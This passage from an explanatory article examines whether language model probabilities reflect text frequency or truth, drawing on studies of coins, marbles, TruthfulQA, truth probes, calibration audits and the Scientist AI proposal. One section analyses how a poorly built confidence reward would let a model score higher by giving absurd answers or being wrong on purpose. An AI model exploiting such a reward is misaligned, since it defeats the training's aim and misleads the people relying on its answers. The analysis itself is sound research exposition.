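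Reporting bias would produce this pattern, since people hardly ever write about laptops buying teachers but may well write about a boy tutoring his nanny because it is odd. The pattern could also arise because the second kind of pair requires more specific knowledge. A model can learn from any text about laptops that they don't buy things, whereas nannies and boys can both tutor. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the scores depended on wording as well as plausibility, whereas the probability of an event is the same however it is worded. Scores were consistent between active and passive versions of a sentence, but less so when synonyms were substituted, as in "The instructor purchased the computer".

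### Events with a known chance

Unlike a settled claim, which is either true or false, a toss of a biased coin has a chance of heads between 0 and 1. Researchers can therefore compare a model's probability for each toss with the correct one, without first collecting a class of similar claims.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested several small open models on 50 variants of the prompt "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. The researchers then added a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time". The base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever percentage the sentence stated. Size made little difference in a family of base models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuned models matched the stated chance slightly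 better, mainly when it was 0% or 100%.

Listing actual flips in the prompt worked better than stating the chance. Three flips already brought the probabilities noticeably closer to the right rate, although even 100 did not bring them all the way. Gupta and colleagues compared this with Bayesian updating, which starts from $\alpha$ imaginary heads and $\beta$ imaginary tails, adds each real flip to the count, and estimates the chance of heads as

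$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Suppose a model starts with the equivalent of 7 heads and 3 tails, which gives an estimate of 0.70 for heads. After ten flips with two heads, the estimate is 9/20, or 0.45, and after 100 flips with 20 heads it is 27/110, or 0.25. The real models fitted this pattern best when the older counts were multiplied by a factor slightly below 1 at each new flip. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight of all the flips never exceeds about ten, which would help explain why 100 flips were not enough.

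An estimate of the chance would do the opposite. It would depend on the stated 20% and not on the listed flips, which add no information once the bias is known. The results make more sense as estimates of text. A list of outcomes usually continues much as it began, but people rarely state a coin's bias and then report a single toss, so pretraining provides few examples from which a model could learn to connect the two.

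Fine-tuned models err in a different way. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) describes a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, from which somebody draws one without looking. The chance of red is 50.3%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, a fine-tuned model, gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

This could be the kind of guessing Wagner and Abend describe, in which a model is rewarded for picking the more likely option, however small its lead. Lovering and colleagues tried to rule this out by instructing the fine-tuned models to produce tokens with probabilities that matched the numbers in the prompt. But training may have made the tendency to guess too strong for an instruction to override.

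Guessing the more likely color doesn't explain all the results, though. For a bag with 51 purple and 98 white marbles, listed in that order, the chance of purple is 0.34. GPT-4o gave purple a probability of 0.25 and GPT-4 Turbo gave it 0.01, but the smaller GPT-4o mini gave it 0.998, which matches neither the chance of purple nor the best guess, white. Across the color problems, GPT-4o mini often chose whichever color came first, but the color words also affected its choice. When white came first, it tended to choose the color with more marbles instead.

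Lovering and colleagues created about 200,000 problems involving colors, everyday scenes and random numbers. On the color problems, a fixed rule that gives 70% to the larger count came closer to the right probabilities than any of the 12 fine-tuned models. The models' main fault was overconfidence. The average entropy of a correct answer was 0.81 bits, and fine-tuning reduced the models' entropy by 0.50 bits on average.

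The eight base models are harder to judge because they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two color words and the rest on other continuations. Lovering and colleagues found that these models were less accurate when one of the two numbers was much more common in text than the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. The GPT models showed the reverse, with correlations of −0.40 to −0.61. Lovering and colleagues take these results as evidence that how often a number appears in the training text distorts the probabilities.

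There may be a simpler explanation. Small numbers tend to be more common in text than large ones, so a big difference in frequency often goes with a big difference in size, which makes the chance far from even. In those cases, a model that spreads its probability evenly has its largest error, and a model that always picks the larger count has its smallest. This alone would produce both signs.

A follow-up, Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), tested newer OpenAI models on 10,000 problems each. GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the first option. GPT-5.2, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, always chose the larger count, which was the best guess. But its probabilities were useless as estimates of chance, because it gave that choice a probability near 1 whether the bag's counts were 98 and 99 or 1 and 99.

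### Common misconceptions

Text can also be wrong. TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and proverbs. One question is which fruit Adam and Eve ate according to the Bible. The Bible doesn't specify the fruit, but many people would say it was an apple. When the test came out in 2021, larger models did worse on it than smaller ones. The text view predicts this, since a model that has learned popular writing better will reproduce more of its mistakes. GPT-4's later improvement came mostly from fine-tuning, so it doesn't count against this explanation.

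*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) compares the probabilities that base models give to the true and false answers supplied with each TruthfulQA question. On average, each question has 3.5 true answers and 4.1 false ones, so picking at random would be right about 46% of the time. The base models did worse than chance. The most probable answer was true on 42% of the questions for the smallest GPT-2 model, 36% for the largest, and 34% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

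Goel then tried to recover the truth from the same probabilities. The idea comes from research on crowds, where the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 to reward answers that are more common than people expect instead of those that are simply the most common. If most people expect everyone to name Sydney as Australia's capital, but a fair number name Canberra, those who said Canberra probably know something. Goel's version for language models scores an answer $r$ to a question $q$ by

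$$\tau(r,q) = \frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r \mid \text{"?"})}$$

The denominator is the probability of the answer after a bare question mark. Holtzman and colleagues used nearly the same formula for a different purpose, to correct for competition between wordings. If the question makes "Sydney" 500 times as likely as it is after the bare question mark, and "Canberra" 4,000 times as likely, "Canberra" gets the higher score, even if "Sydney" is still the more probable answer.

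The table gives the share of questions on which each method chose a true answer. The middle column allows for length by using the average log-probability per token:

| Base model | Most probable answer | Most probable per token | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, largest | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
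| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The ratio beat the plain probability for every model, by 24 percentage points for the smallest LLaMA-2. But correcting for length alone gave 20 of those 24 points. True answers on this test are often careful and therefore long, like "The Bible does not specify what kind of fruit Adam and Eve ate", which lowers their probability. The ratio also removes this penalty, because a long answer is improbable with or without the question. For LLaMA-2, then, the benefit specific to surprise is only about 4 to 7 points, and the poor result for plain probability is weaker evidence than it seems that the models favor false answers. For GPT-2, correcting for length made little difference, and the ratio still helped.

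The method fails systematically on some kinds of questions. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, it raised accuracy from 33% to 73% on questions labeled as misconceptions, but lowered it from 75% to 8% on those labeled as misinformation, where the best answer is often "I have no comment". No particular question makes that reply much more likely, so its ratio is low. In principle, the method can also favor a misconception tied to one question, since the question about Eden makes "apple" much more likely than it is elsewhere. Goel notes that the guarantees for crowds don't carry over, because they assume separate people who make their own observations.

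*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) makes a more theoretical proposal. One sentence entails another when the second must be true if the first is. If one can extract this relation from a perfect model of text, then text statistics contain a good deal of meaning. But knowing which sentences follow from which doesn't tell anyone which sentences are true. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" both entail "Australia has a capital", though only the second is true.

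### Training on mixed true and false text

Nobody knows exactly how often each false claim appears on the web. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on artificial text. In the main experiment, the text contained 5,000 math problems, and each appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched the frequencies in the text would split its probability evenly between the two solutions, while one that tracked truth perfectly would put it all on the correct one.

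Scoring such a model by how often it gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one is misleading. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, did so in 87% of pairs. But a problem had 12 possible errors on average. A model that hasn't memorized which one appeared in training has to divide the half of the probability that goes to wrong solutions among all of them. The correct solution then has a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04, so the correct one scores higher in every comparison even though the model has only matched the frequencies.

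Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the possible wrong solutions. The correct solution's share was 59.0%, compared with the 50% that would match the text exactly. This is a small but real departure from text frequency towards truth, and the loss penalizes it only slightly. If a model gave the correct solution 59% on every problem, its average loss per solution would be about 0.016 higher than at 50%. In the three smaller models, the correct solution's share was below 50%, partly because they gave probability to errors that never occurred in the text.

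The preference disappeared when the errors followed a consistent false rule, one for each type of problem. The correct solution then had a share of 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Larger models, tested on problems they hadn't seen, gave similar results:

| How the text chose its wrong solutions | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion |
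|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By a table that depends on one visible digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| No wrong solutions in the text | 97.2% | 99.0% |

In the third row, a rule that a model can learn produced the wrong answer by adding to the correct product an amount that depended on the last digit of one number in the problem. The share fell below 50%, but in the 474-million-parameter model the correct solution still had 65% against the wrong solution that the rule produces. The remaining probability went to other wrong solutions, so the drop doesn't mean that the models preferred the false answer. Krestnikov concedes that the models may simply have become less sure of the correct arithmetic.

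The title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has since largely withdrawn. Minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to finding the shortest code for the text. Correct solutions all follow from a few rules of arithmetic, whereas each random error has to be stored separately, so a model with limited capacity might favor the truth because it takes less code to represent. A consistent false rule takes about as little code as the true one, which would explain why the preference disappears.

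If the compression explanation were right, the model would give the truth more probability when the false rule takes more room to store. Krestnikov tested false rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so it didn't rise. The share also didn't rise in a second test with up to ten competing false rules, although the pairwise score rose from 47% to 90%. That increase was the main evidence in an earlier version of the paper. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as an established cause.

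The 55.6% result is also an exception, because that false rule was consistent too. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but it is unknown why this matters. The results support the conclusion that these models slightly favor the truth when errors are unpredictable, but usually don't when errors are consistent with each other.

That result is discouraging for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, because people who share a misconception make the same mistake. When Krestnikov made 60% of the solutions consistently false, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. The models also failed to favor the truth after training on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". These were small models trained on narrow material. A model trained on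 the whole web could learn thousands of facts related to a claim about Paris, and a falsehood would be much harder to keep consistent with all of them.

### Truth and likelihood inside the network

Even if output probabilities follow text, a network might represent truth internally to predict what reliable writers will say. Researchers look for this with probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal states as it processes sentences labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark's 2024 probe subtracts the average state for false sentences from the average for true ones and uses the difference as a direction from falsehood to truth.

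Such a direction could also lead from unlikely text to likely text. "The city of Mâcon is located in France" is true, and people are much more likely to write it than to place Mâcon in Ecuador. Negated sentences make a better test because a sentence like "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia" is true, but few people have any reason to write it.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested several kinds of probe on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, both base and fine-tuned. The test sentences were about cities, medicines and definitions, and about half were negated. They also included sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false.

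The probe by Marks and Tegmark and two similar ones did moderately well on the subject they were trained on but poorly on the others. They also often confidently labeled the sentences about invented things as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation of truth to work the same way across subjects, and by that standard these probes hadn't found one. Herrmann and Levinstein also ask for values that can express degrees of confidence. Many probes only measure how far a state lies from a dividing line, and rescaling that distance to fit between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a calibrated probability.

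Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that classifies claims as true, false or neither. It can use every word of a sentence instead of only the last, and it transferred better. The directions it found for truth and falsehood were not opposites, so the network does not represent them as two ends of a single scale. It may therefore represent a claim as not true without representing it as false.

They also tested whether the network uses these directions. Just before a model completed a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in", they shifted its internal state along the direction for truth and measured how much this changed the probability of "Latvia" compared with a random shift of the same length. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their own probe and 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's.

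This is good evidence that the direction affects the output, which was the hardest of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to test from outputs alone. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth, because "Latvia" is also the most likely word there in ordinary text. A direction that represented likely text would also favor it over a random word. Shifting the state on TruthfulQA questions, where the popular answer is false, would distinguish the two possibilities much better.

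Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested how stable models' judgments of truth are. They asked 21 open models, again both base and fine-tuned, whether sentences were true, false or neither, then asked again after putting 100 made-up statements at the start of the prompt. Some statements came from known fiction, like "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others were about places the researchers had invented, like "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

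The newly invented places generally disrupted the models' answers more than the fictional ones did. In many of the tests, the models stopped accepting more than half of the true sentences they had accepted before. Some of this change is reasonable, since a reader who has just seen 100 nonexistent cities might well doubt the next unfamiliar name. But Surat is in India whatever sentences come before the question, so a model with a stable representation of that fact should keep the same answer.

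## Whether a model can be trained to estimate truth instead

Pretraining scores a model on the next token, and ordinary reward training scores it on the quality of its replies. Neither score directly measures whether the model gives true claims the right probability. Developers can add training that measures this directly, or relabel the text so that the model also learns to predict truth. Each method changes the reference class, the counted property or both, though the new property isn't always truth.

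### Stated confidence

The simplest change is to have the model write the probability in its reply, as in "Canberra, 70% sure". Wagner and Abend argue for this mainly because it separates choosing an answer from reporting how likely it is to be right. The model can give its best answer every time and still mark it "70%". The reference class is then all the claims that the model marks "70%", and the counted property is whether each claim is true or, in a test, matches the answer key.

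*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early paper on the idea, compares three ways to get the probability that a model's answer to a question like 952 − 55 is right. The first uses the token probability of the answer, and the second uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" placed after the answer. In the third, the model writes its confidence as a number or phrase, such as "61%" or "medium confidence". The last two also suit questions with several correct answers, and only the third works without access to token probabilities.

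In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the probabilities models state in writing were better calibrated than their output probabilities. Wagner and Abend see this as support for their view, but they add that the two numbers come from different distributions, so they aren't a good and a bad measurement of the same thing. More recently, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found stated probabilities much more informative for strong models than for weak ones.

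However, when a model is asked how confident it is and writes "70%", the number may not estimate the chance that its answer is true. The model generates the number as tokens, like any other text. A base model writes "70%" because people would write it there, and a reward-trained model may write it because raters liked replies that sounded that confident.

### Why a base model's written forecasts might match events

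Cross-entropy loss calibrates a model's token probabilities, but it doesn't necessarily calibrate the forecasts that the model writes. People debated this point online after OpenAI reported that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated. Suppose writers put "90%" on 100 future events, of which 75 happen. A perfect model of their text also writes "90%" on those events, so its forecasts are 15 percentage points too high even though its token probabilities are calibrated. If the writers always round to the nearest 10%, so will the model.

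OpenAI's result also doesn't show that the model's written forecasts matched events, because it concerned the probabilities of answer letters.

If a base model's forecasts were well calibrated, one explanation would be that the forecasts in its training text were too. Skeptics found this very unlikely, since people are often poor judges of their own certainty. The explanation is more plausible for a narrow kind of text, such as weather bulletins. A prompt that looks like a bulletin could lead the model to imitate professional forecasters, who check their past forecasts against the weather, and the model would then be about as well calibrated as they are. Its training would not have made it more accurate than the forecasters.

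Averaging the forecasts a model might produce could also help. Suppose each of 100 events has a 70% chance, and for each event half of the writers say 90% and the other half say 50%. A single forecast sampled from a perfect text model is as badly calibrated as a single writer's. But the model gives 90% and 50% a token probability of 0.5 each, so the average weighted by those probabilities is the correct 70%. Averaging removes errors that differ between writers, but not errors they share. If everybody overestimates the chance of a war, the average will also be too high.

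One can also get a forecast without asking the model for a number, by giving it the start of a news story, sampling many continuations, and counting how many include the event. Here calibration to text does help directly, if the start of the story is representative and writers don't favor some endings over others. Reporting bias is a reason to doubt the second condition, and it would probably make the method predict far too many plane crashes.

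To train a model to write probabilities that match events, someone has to score those probabilities against what happened. None of these explanations makes matching events a goal of training.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A scoring rule can do this. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. If an answer has a chance $a$ of being right and the model writes the confidence $q$, the expected reward is

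$$a - \bigl[a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2\bigr] = a^2 - (q-a)^2$$

For any given answer, this is highest at $q = a$, where it equals $a^2$. Since $a^2$ is larger for likelier answers, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If "Canberra" has a 70% chance of being correct, the model earns 0.49 on average by writing "70%" and 0.40 by writing "100%". If "Sydney" has a 30% chance, giving that answer and writing "30%" would earn 0.09.

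The reward's two parts, the 1 for a right answer and the penalty on stated confidence, have to be chosen together. With the squared-error penalty alone, the model could earn the maximum by giving an absurd answer and writing "0%". Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, while keeping the 1 for a right answer, has a similar flaw. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19, on average, while the absurd answer earns 0. Below a chance of about 65%, the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. This happens even though the logarithmic score is strictly proper, because that property guarantees honest confidence in a given answer but not a sensible choice of answer.

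This training changes what the model's probability measures, from how often a string comes next to how often an answer matches the key. The reference class depends on which questions the model can distinguish. If it can't distinguish two groups of questions, it gives both the same probability, and the best value is its share of right answers across both groups combined.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) audits two models whose developers trained them to return calibrated probabilities. Both take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for every option in one pass without writing a reply. Laya has public weights, and its code shows a reward built from strictly proper scoring rules, combined with cross-entropy. Jev is closed, and its vendor describes a reinforcement learning stage aimed at calibration but hasn't published the reward.

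The main test used requests to a digital assistant, with five options for what the user wanted. On 1,000 requests in Portuguese, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 2.0 percentage points. Three released versions of Laya were right 73% to 74% of the time and had calibration errors of 5.1 to 15.8 points. One was clearly overconfident and another clearly underconfident. Adjusting the temperature using separate requests lowered all three calibration errors to about 4 points. Training with proper scoring rules had therefore not been enough to calibrate Laya on a new task. After further training on 11,274 labeled Portuguese requests, one version had a calibration error of 1.8 points even before a temperature adjustment.

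Brom and Weigang then tried Jev on other kinds of question:

| What the model had to choose | Jev's calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| What a user wants from a digital assistant (Portuguese) | 2.0 |
| The category of a news headline | 7.6 |
| Whether a Portuguese news text is real or fake | 8.7 |
| A fact-checker's rating of a political claim | 16.2 |
| The sentiment of a tweet about finance | 17.1 |

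The political claims come closest to testing whether a model can estimate truth, and Jev did badly on them. Its most confident ratings had an average confidence of 0.82 but an accuracy of 0.60. Part of the difficulty is that Jev had to predict which of six ratings a fact-checker chose, and a model that sees only the claim may have no way to do that. The task became easier when Brom and Weigang merged the ratings into a true side and a false side. On the same claims, 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident decisions were then right.

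These results show that good calibration on one kind of question is only weak evidence of good calibration on another. They don't show how well scoring-rule training transfers in general, because Jev's reward and training data are secret, and its training may have been closer to some of these tasks than to others. A modest number of labels can correct much of the miscalibration. With a temperature fitted on 1,000 labeled examples of each new task, Laya's calibration error was between 0.6 and 4.8 points.

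Calibration carried over much better between languages. Jev's error was between 0.9 and 3.0 points in every language version of the assistant requests, but a rule based on its confidence still failed in most of them. Brom and Weigang used English requests to choose a confidence cutoff above which at least 95% of the answers should be right. Only 8 of the 51 other versions met that target. In English, the cutoff accepted more than 99% of the requests and 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, so a drop in accuracy of slightly more than one percentage point was enough to miss the target. The target applied to one reference class, the accepted answers, which contained more mistakes in most other languages.

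### Training a model to match a given distribution

Models can also be trained without answer keys. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on prompts that ask for one random number from a stated distribution. The prompts covered 24 families of distributions, with 1,988 combinations of family and settings.

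They tried two methods. The first computes the right probability for every possible next token and trains the model to match it. Suppose the permitted outputs are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token. The first token should be "1" or "2", each with probability 0.5. After "1", the next should be "0" with probability 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and "2" with probability 0.6. The second method draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model on them with ordinary cross-entropy loss. It has the same optimum but needs many more examples.

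Baldelli and colleagues drew 1,000 numbers from the models for each prompt and measured how far, on average, the samples would have to move to match the target distribution. On 12 families of distributions left out of training, both methods typically cut this distance by a factor of two to four. Some closely resembled the training families, but others were of a new kind. One had four separate peaks, whereas no training family had more than one peak inside its range. The models' answers also became more varied when asked for things like a random city. The number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability grew by a factor of ten to a hundred. Some models lost other abilities, especially in arithmetic.

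This is better transfer than in the audit, but the counted property is different. Here it is whether the model produces a particular output, the reference class is the model's replies to one prompt, and the prompt fixes the correct frequency. Baldelli and colleagues say they mean calibration in this sense, not calibrated uncertainty about facts. Such training might fix the failures with coins and marbles, where the prompt gives the chances, but a question about Australia's capital gives no chances to match. Even if a model can produce "Canberra" exactly 70% of the time on request, it still needs some other basis for estimating that 70% is right.

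*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* had proposed training of this kind, with tasks such as drawing baby names from a given year at their real frequencies, in the hope that the skill would generalize. The results of Baldelli and colleagues suggest that it partly does. The proposal was meant to make invented facts easier to detect. If a model's answers varied whenever it was guessing, inconsistent answers would be a reliable sign of invention. Fine-tuning that makes a model repeat one guess removes that sign.

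### Separating facts from claims in the training data

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose the more radical step of relabeling the training data. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build the system they describe, Scientist AI.

The training data would contain two kinds of record. Factual records would be direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. Every other record would state that somebody wrote something, and give the source, place and date. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth is flat would become "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is a true record of a false claim. Users could then ask for the probability of the claim itself, written as a factual record, separately from the probability that somebody would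 write it.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a system that, given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", would reply with a probability that it is true, such as 0.05. An ordinary language model given the same words returns probabilities for the words that might follow.

The learning target is a Bayesian posterior. Start with a prior $P_0$, a probability for every way the world might be, and condition it on the whole dataset $D_n$. For a claim $y$ and some context $x$, the target is

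$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

The prior should be broad and favor simpler explanations. Here the property counted is whether the claim is true, but nobody chooses a reference class, because the posterior is based on all the data at once. The target resembles the possible-worlds method of Bacchus and colleagues in this respect, and its values likewise depend on the prior and on the language used to describe the worlds.

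A small case shows how the two questions come apart. Suppose that either Canberra or Sydney is the capital, with equal prior probability, and that each writer independently names the right city with probability 0.7. Seven of ten writers say "Canberra" and three say "Sydney". The odds in favor of Canberra are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3} \approx 29.6$$

so the probability that Canberra is the capital is about 0.97. The probability that the next writer will say "Canberra" is 0.97 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0.3, or about 0.69. With more writers in the same proportions, the first number approaches 1 and the second approaches 0.7. A single model of the world gives both, and the form of the question determines which one the user gets. Bengio and colleagues argue that their system could also recover ordinary next-token probabilities, by asking about statements of the form "the text continues with this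 token".

Because factual records would be scarce outside science and mathematics, Bengio and colleagues require the model to consider "X is true" as one possible cause whenever a record states that somebody wrote X. Other causes might be that the writer was joking or wanted to sell something. Training on unverified text would then still adjust the probability of X, according to how well the truth of X helps explain who wrote what.

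This approach depends on two assumptions, which the paper supports with informal arguments. The first is that facts about the world will be central to the best explanations of the data. One fact can explain why thousands of people in different countries make the same claim, while a theory limited to their statements has to account for each one separately. The second is that the factual form of a sentence will keep its ordinary meaning in the model. Bengio and colleagues think it will, because the sentence has to be consistent with paraphrases, translations, measurements and whatever follows from it.

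The first assumption matters in the Canberra example, which took writers to be right 70% of the time. If Sydney were the capital and writers were right only 30% of the time, the ten texts would be exactly as probable, so they can't show which explanation is correct. To decide, the model needs other evidence about these writers, such as their record on claims that somebody has measured. The sources and dates in the data are there partly to provide this evidence. But if a group of writers is reliable about measurable things and shares a mistake about something else, their record will mislead the model.

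Krestnikov's experiments are also a reason for caution, because small models mostly failed to favor the truth when the errors followed a consistent rule. The experiments didn't test Scientist AI, since those models had no labels and no facts as possible causes. But they do suggest that the truth may explain the data only slightly better than a consistent falsehood does.

Bengio and colleagues prove that a trained model will rarely be more confident than the posterior justifies, assuming that training brings its probabilities close to the posterior on nearly all the questions users will ask. For instance, the model will seldom give a claim more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, because the two numbers would then differ by more than 0.05. The proof is sound, but it compares the model with the posterior, not with the facts. The paper acknowledges that the posterior can itself be wrong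 if the data are poor or the prior is bad. Its main theorem is about safety and bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous model, given further assumptions about how rare such models are and how little training favors them.

The paper reports no working system. It lists requirements for the relabeling step but gives no complete algorithm, and it leaves tests of its assumptions to future work. LawZero also says that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. The proposal therefore offers a well-defined target for training a model to estimate truth and an argument that training could reach it.

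### Labels for source and date

*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* proposes labels for author, date and type so that a model can be trained to answer many different queries consistently. A user would supply a piece of data and a query, such as "infer the date" or "infer the text". Inferring an author from a text should agree with generating text in that author's style, as Bayes' rule requires.

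These labels let the user choose a narrower reference class, but the probability is still a frequency in text. If careful geographers write "Canberra" 95% of the time, asking for a careful geographer's text gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, however much evidence the data contain that Canberra is the capital. Bengio and colleagues' system would use the same label as evidence about the geographer's reliability, and its probability that Canberra is the capital could be higher or lower than 0.95.

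One requirement in the essay comes closer to truth. Answers to purely factual questions should stay the same when somebody rewords the question or the text that the answer comes from. A pure estimate of text frequency would often fail this test, but a model could pass it and still be wrong, for example by answering "Sydney" to every version of "What is the capital of Australia?"

### Claims that nobody can check

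Scoring rules need claims labeled true or false, and those labels exist only for claims that somebody has been able to check by measurement or proof. A model might be perfectly calibrated on arithmetic, capitals and last week's weather, but the question of why a minister resigned belongs to a different reference class. Two models with identical scores on every checkable claim could assign entirely different probabilities to the same explanation for the resignation, and those scores would not show which model to believe.

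Bengio and colleagues first reply that people use the same grammar and much of the same vocabulary for claims they can check and claims they can't, and that language models already handle sentences that weren't in their training data. A model that has learned what it means for "X is true" to hold in one domain may therefore apply it in another. The audit of Jev gives reason for caution, because Jev's calibration error was low in every language Brom and Weigang tried but rose sharply when the kind of question changed. Understanding the words of a new kind of question is evidently easier for a model than estimating how often its answers will be wrong.

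A better reply is that unlabeled claims still leave evidence. Nobody can measure a minister's motives directly, but those motives affect what colleagues and opponents later say and what diaries record. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk that preceded the paper, Bengio (2025) answers the worry about scarce labels by arguing that the model must estimate whether X is true every time it explains why somebody wrote X. Training that applies scoring rules only to a quiz has no equivalent step. The reply is convincing when many sources with different interests would have written something different if the claim were false. If they would all have written the same thing either way, the text contains no evidence about whether the claim is true.

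The meaning of these unobserved claims could also change during training. A variable labeled "the minister resigned over the budget" might come to stand for what informed people would say about the resignation, which predicts the text just as well. Bengio named this drift when asked which part of the program might prove hard, and said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare the meaning of the variables with how an ordinary language model understands the same words. The paper adds other tests, such as checking that the answers agree across translations and don't contradict each other. These tests need no labels, but a consistent account of what informed people would say could pass many of them.

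Bengio also argues that the system can reply "unknown" when its probability is not close to 0 or 1, and that users can rely on its confident answers, given enough data and computation. For questions whose answers remain uncertain, he proposes asking about the posterior probability instead. For example, the claim "the minister resigned over the budget" may never be labeled true or false. But once somebody has fixed the prior and the data, mathematics determines whether the claim's posterior probability is between 0.90 and 0.95, so a model could in principle learn to judge such statements correctly.

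This makes the target definite, but it again changes which property is counted. The model would be right if it had calculated the posterior correctly, whatever the minister's reasons were. Hájek's question to believers in subjective probability then applies to the prior, because someone still has to explain why its results are a good guide to the facts.

Part of the dispute can be tested. Researchers could choose a subject with reliable labels, such as the outcomes of medical trials, remove those labels from the training data but keep what people wrote about the subject, and check whether the model's probabilities match the outcomes. They could repeat this for subjects less and less like those still labeled in the training data. The audit of Jev was a similar test, although the auditors didn't know what the vendor had trained it on. A model that passed many such tests would deserve some trust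 about the minister's motives, just as a historian whose claims about missing documents were often confirmed when the documents were found deserves some trust about those still missing.
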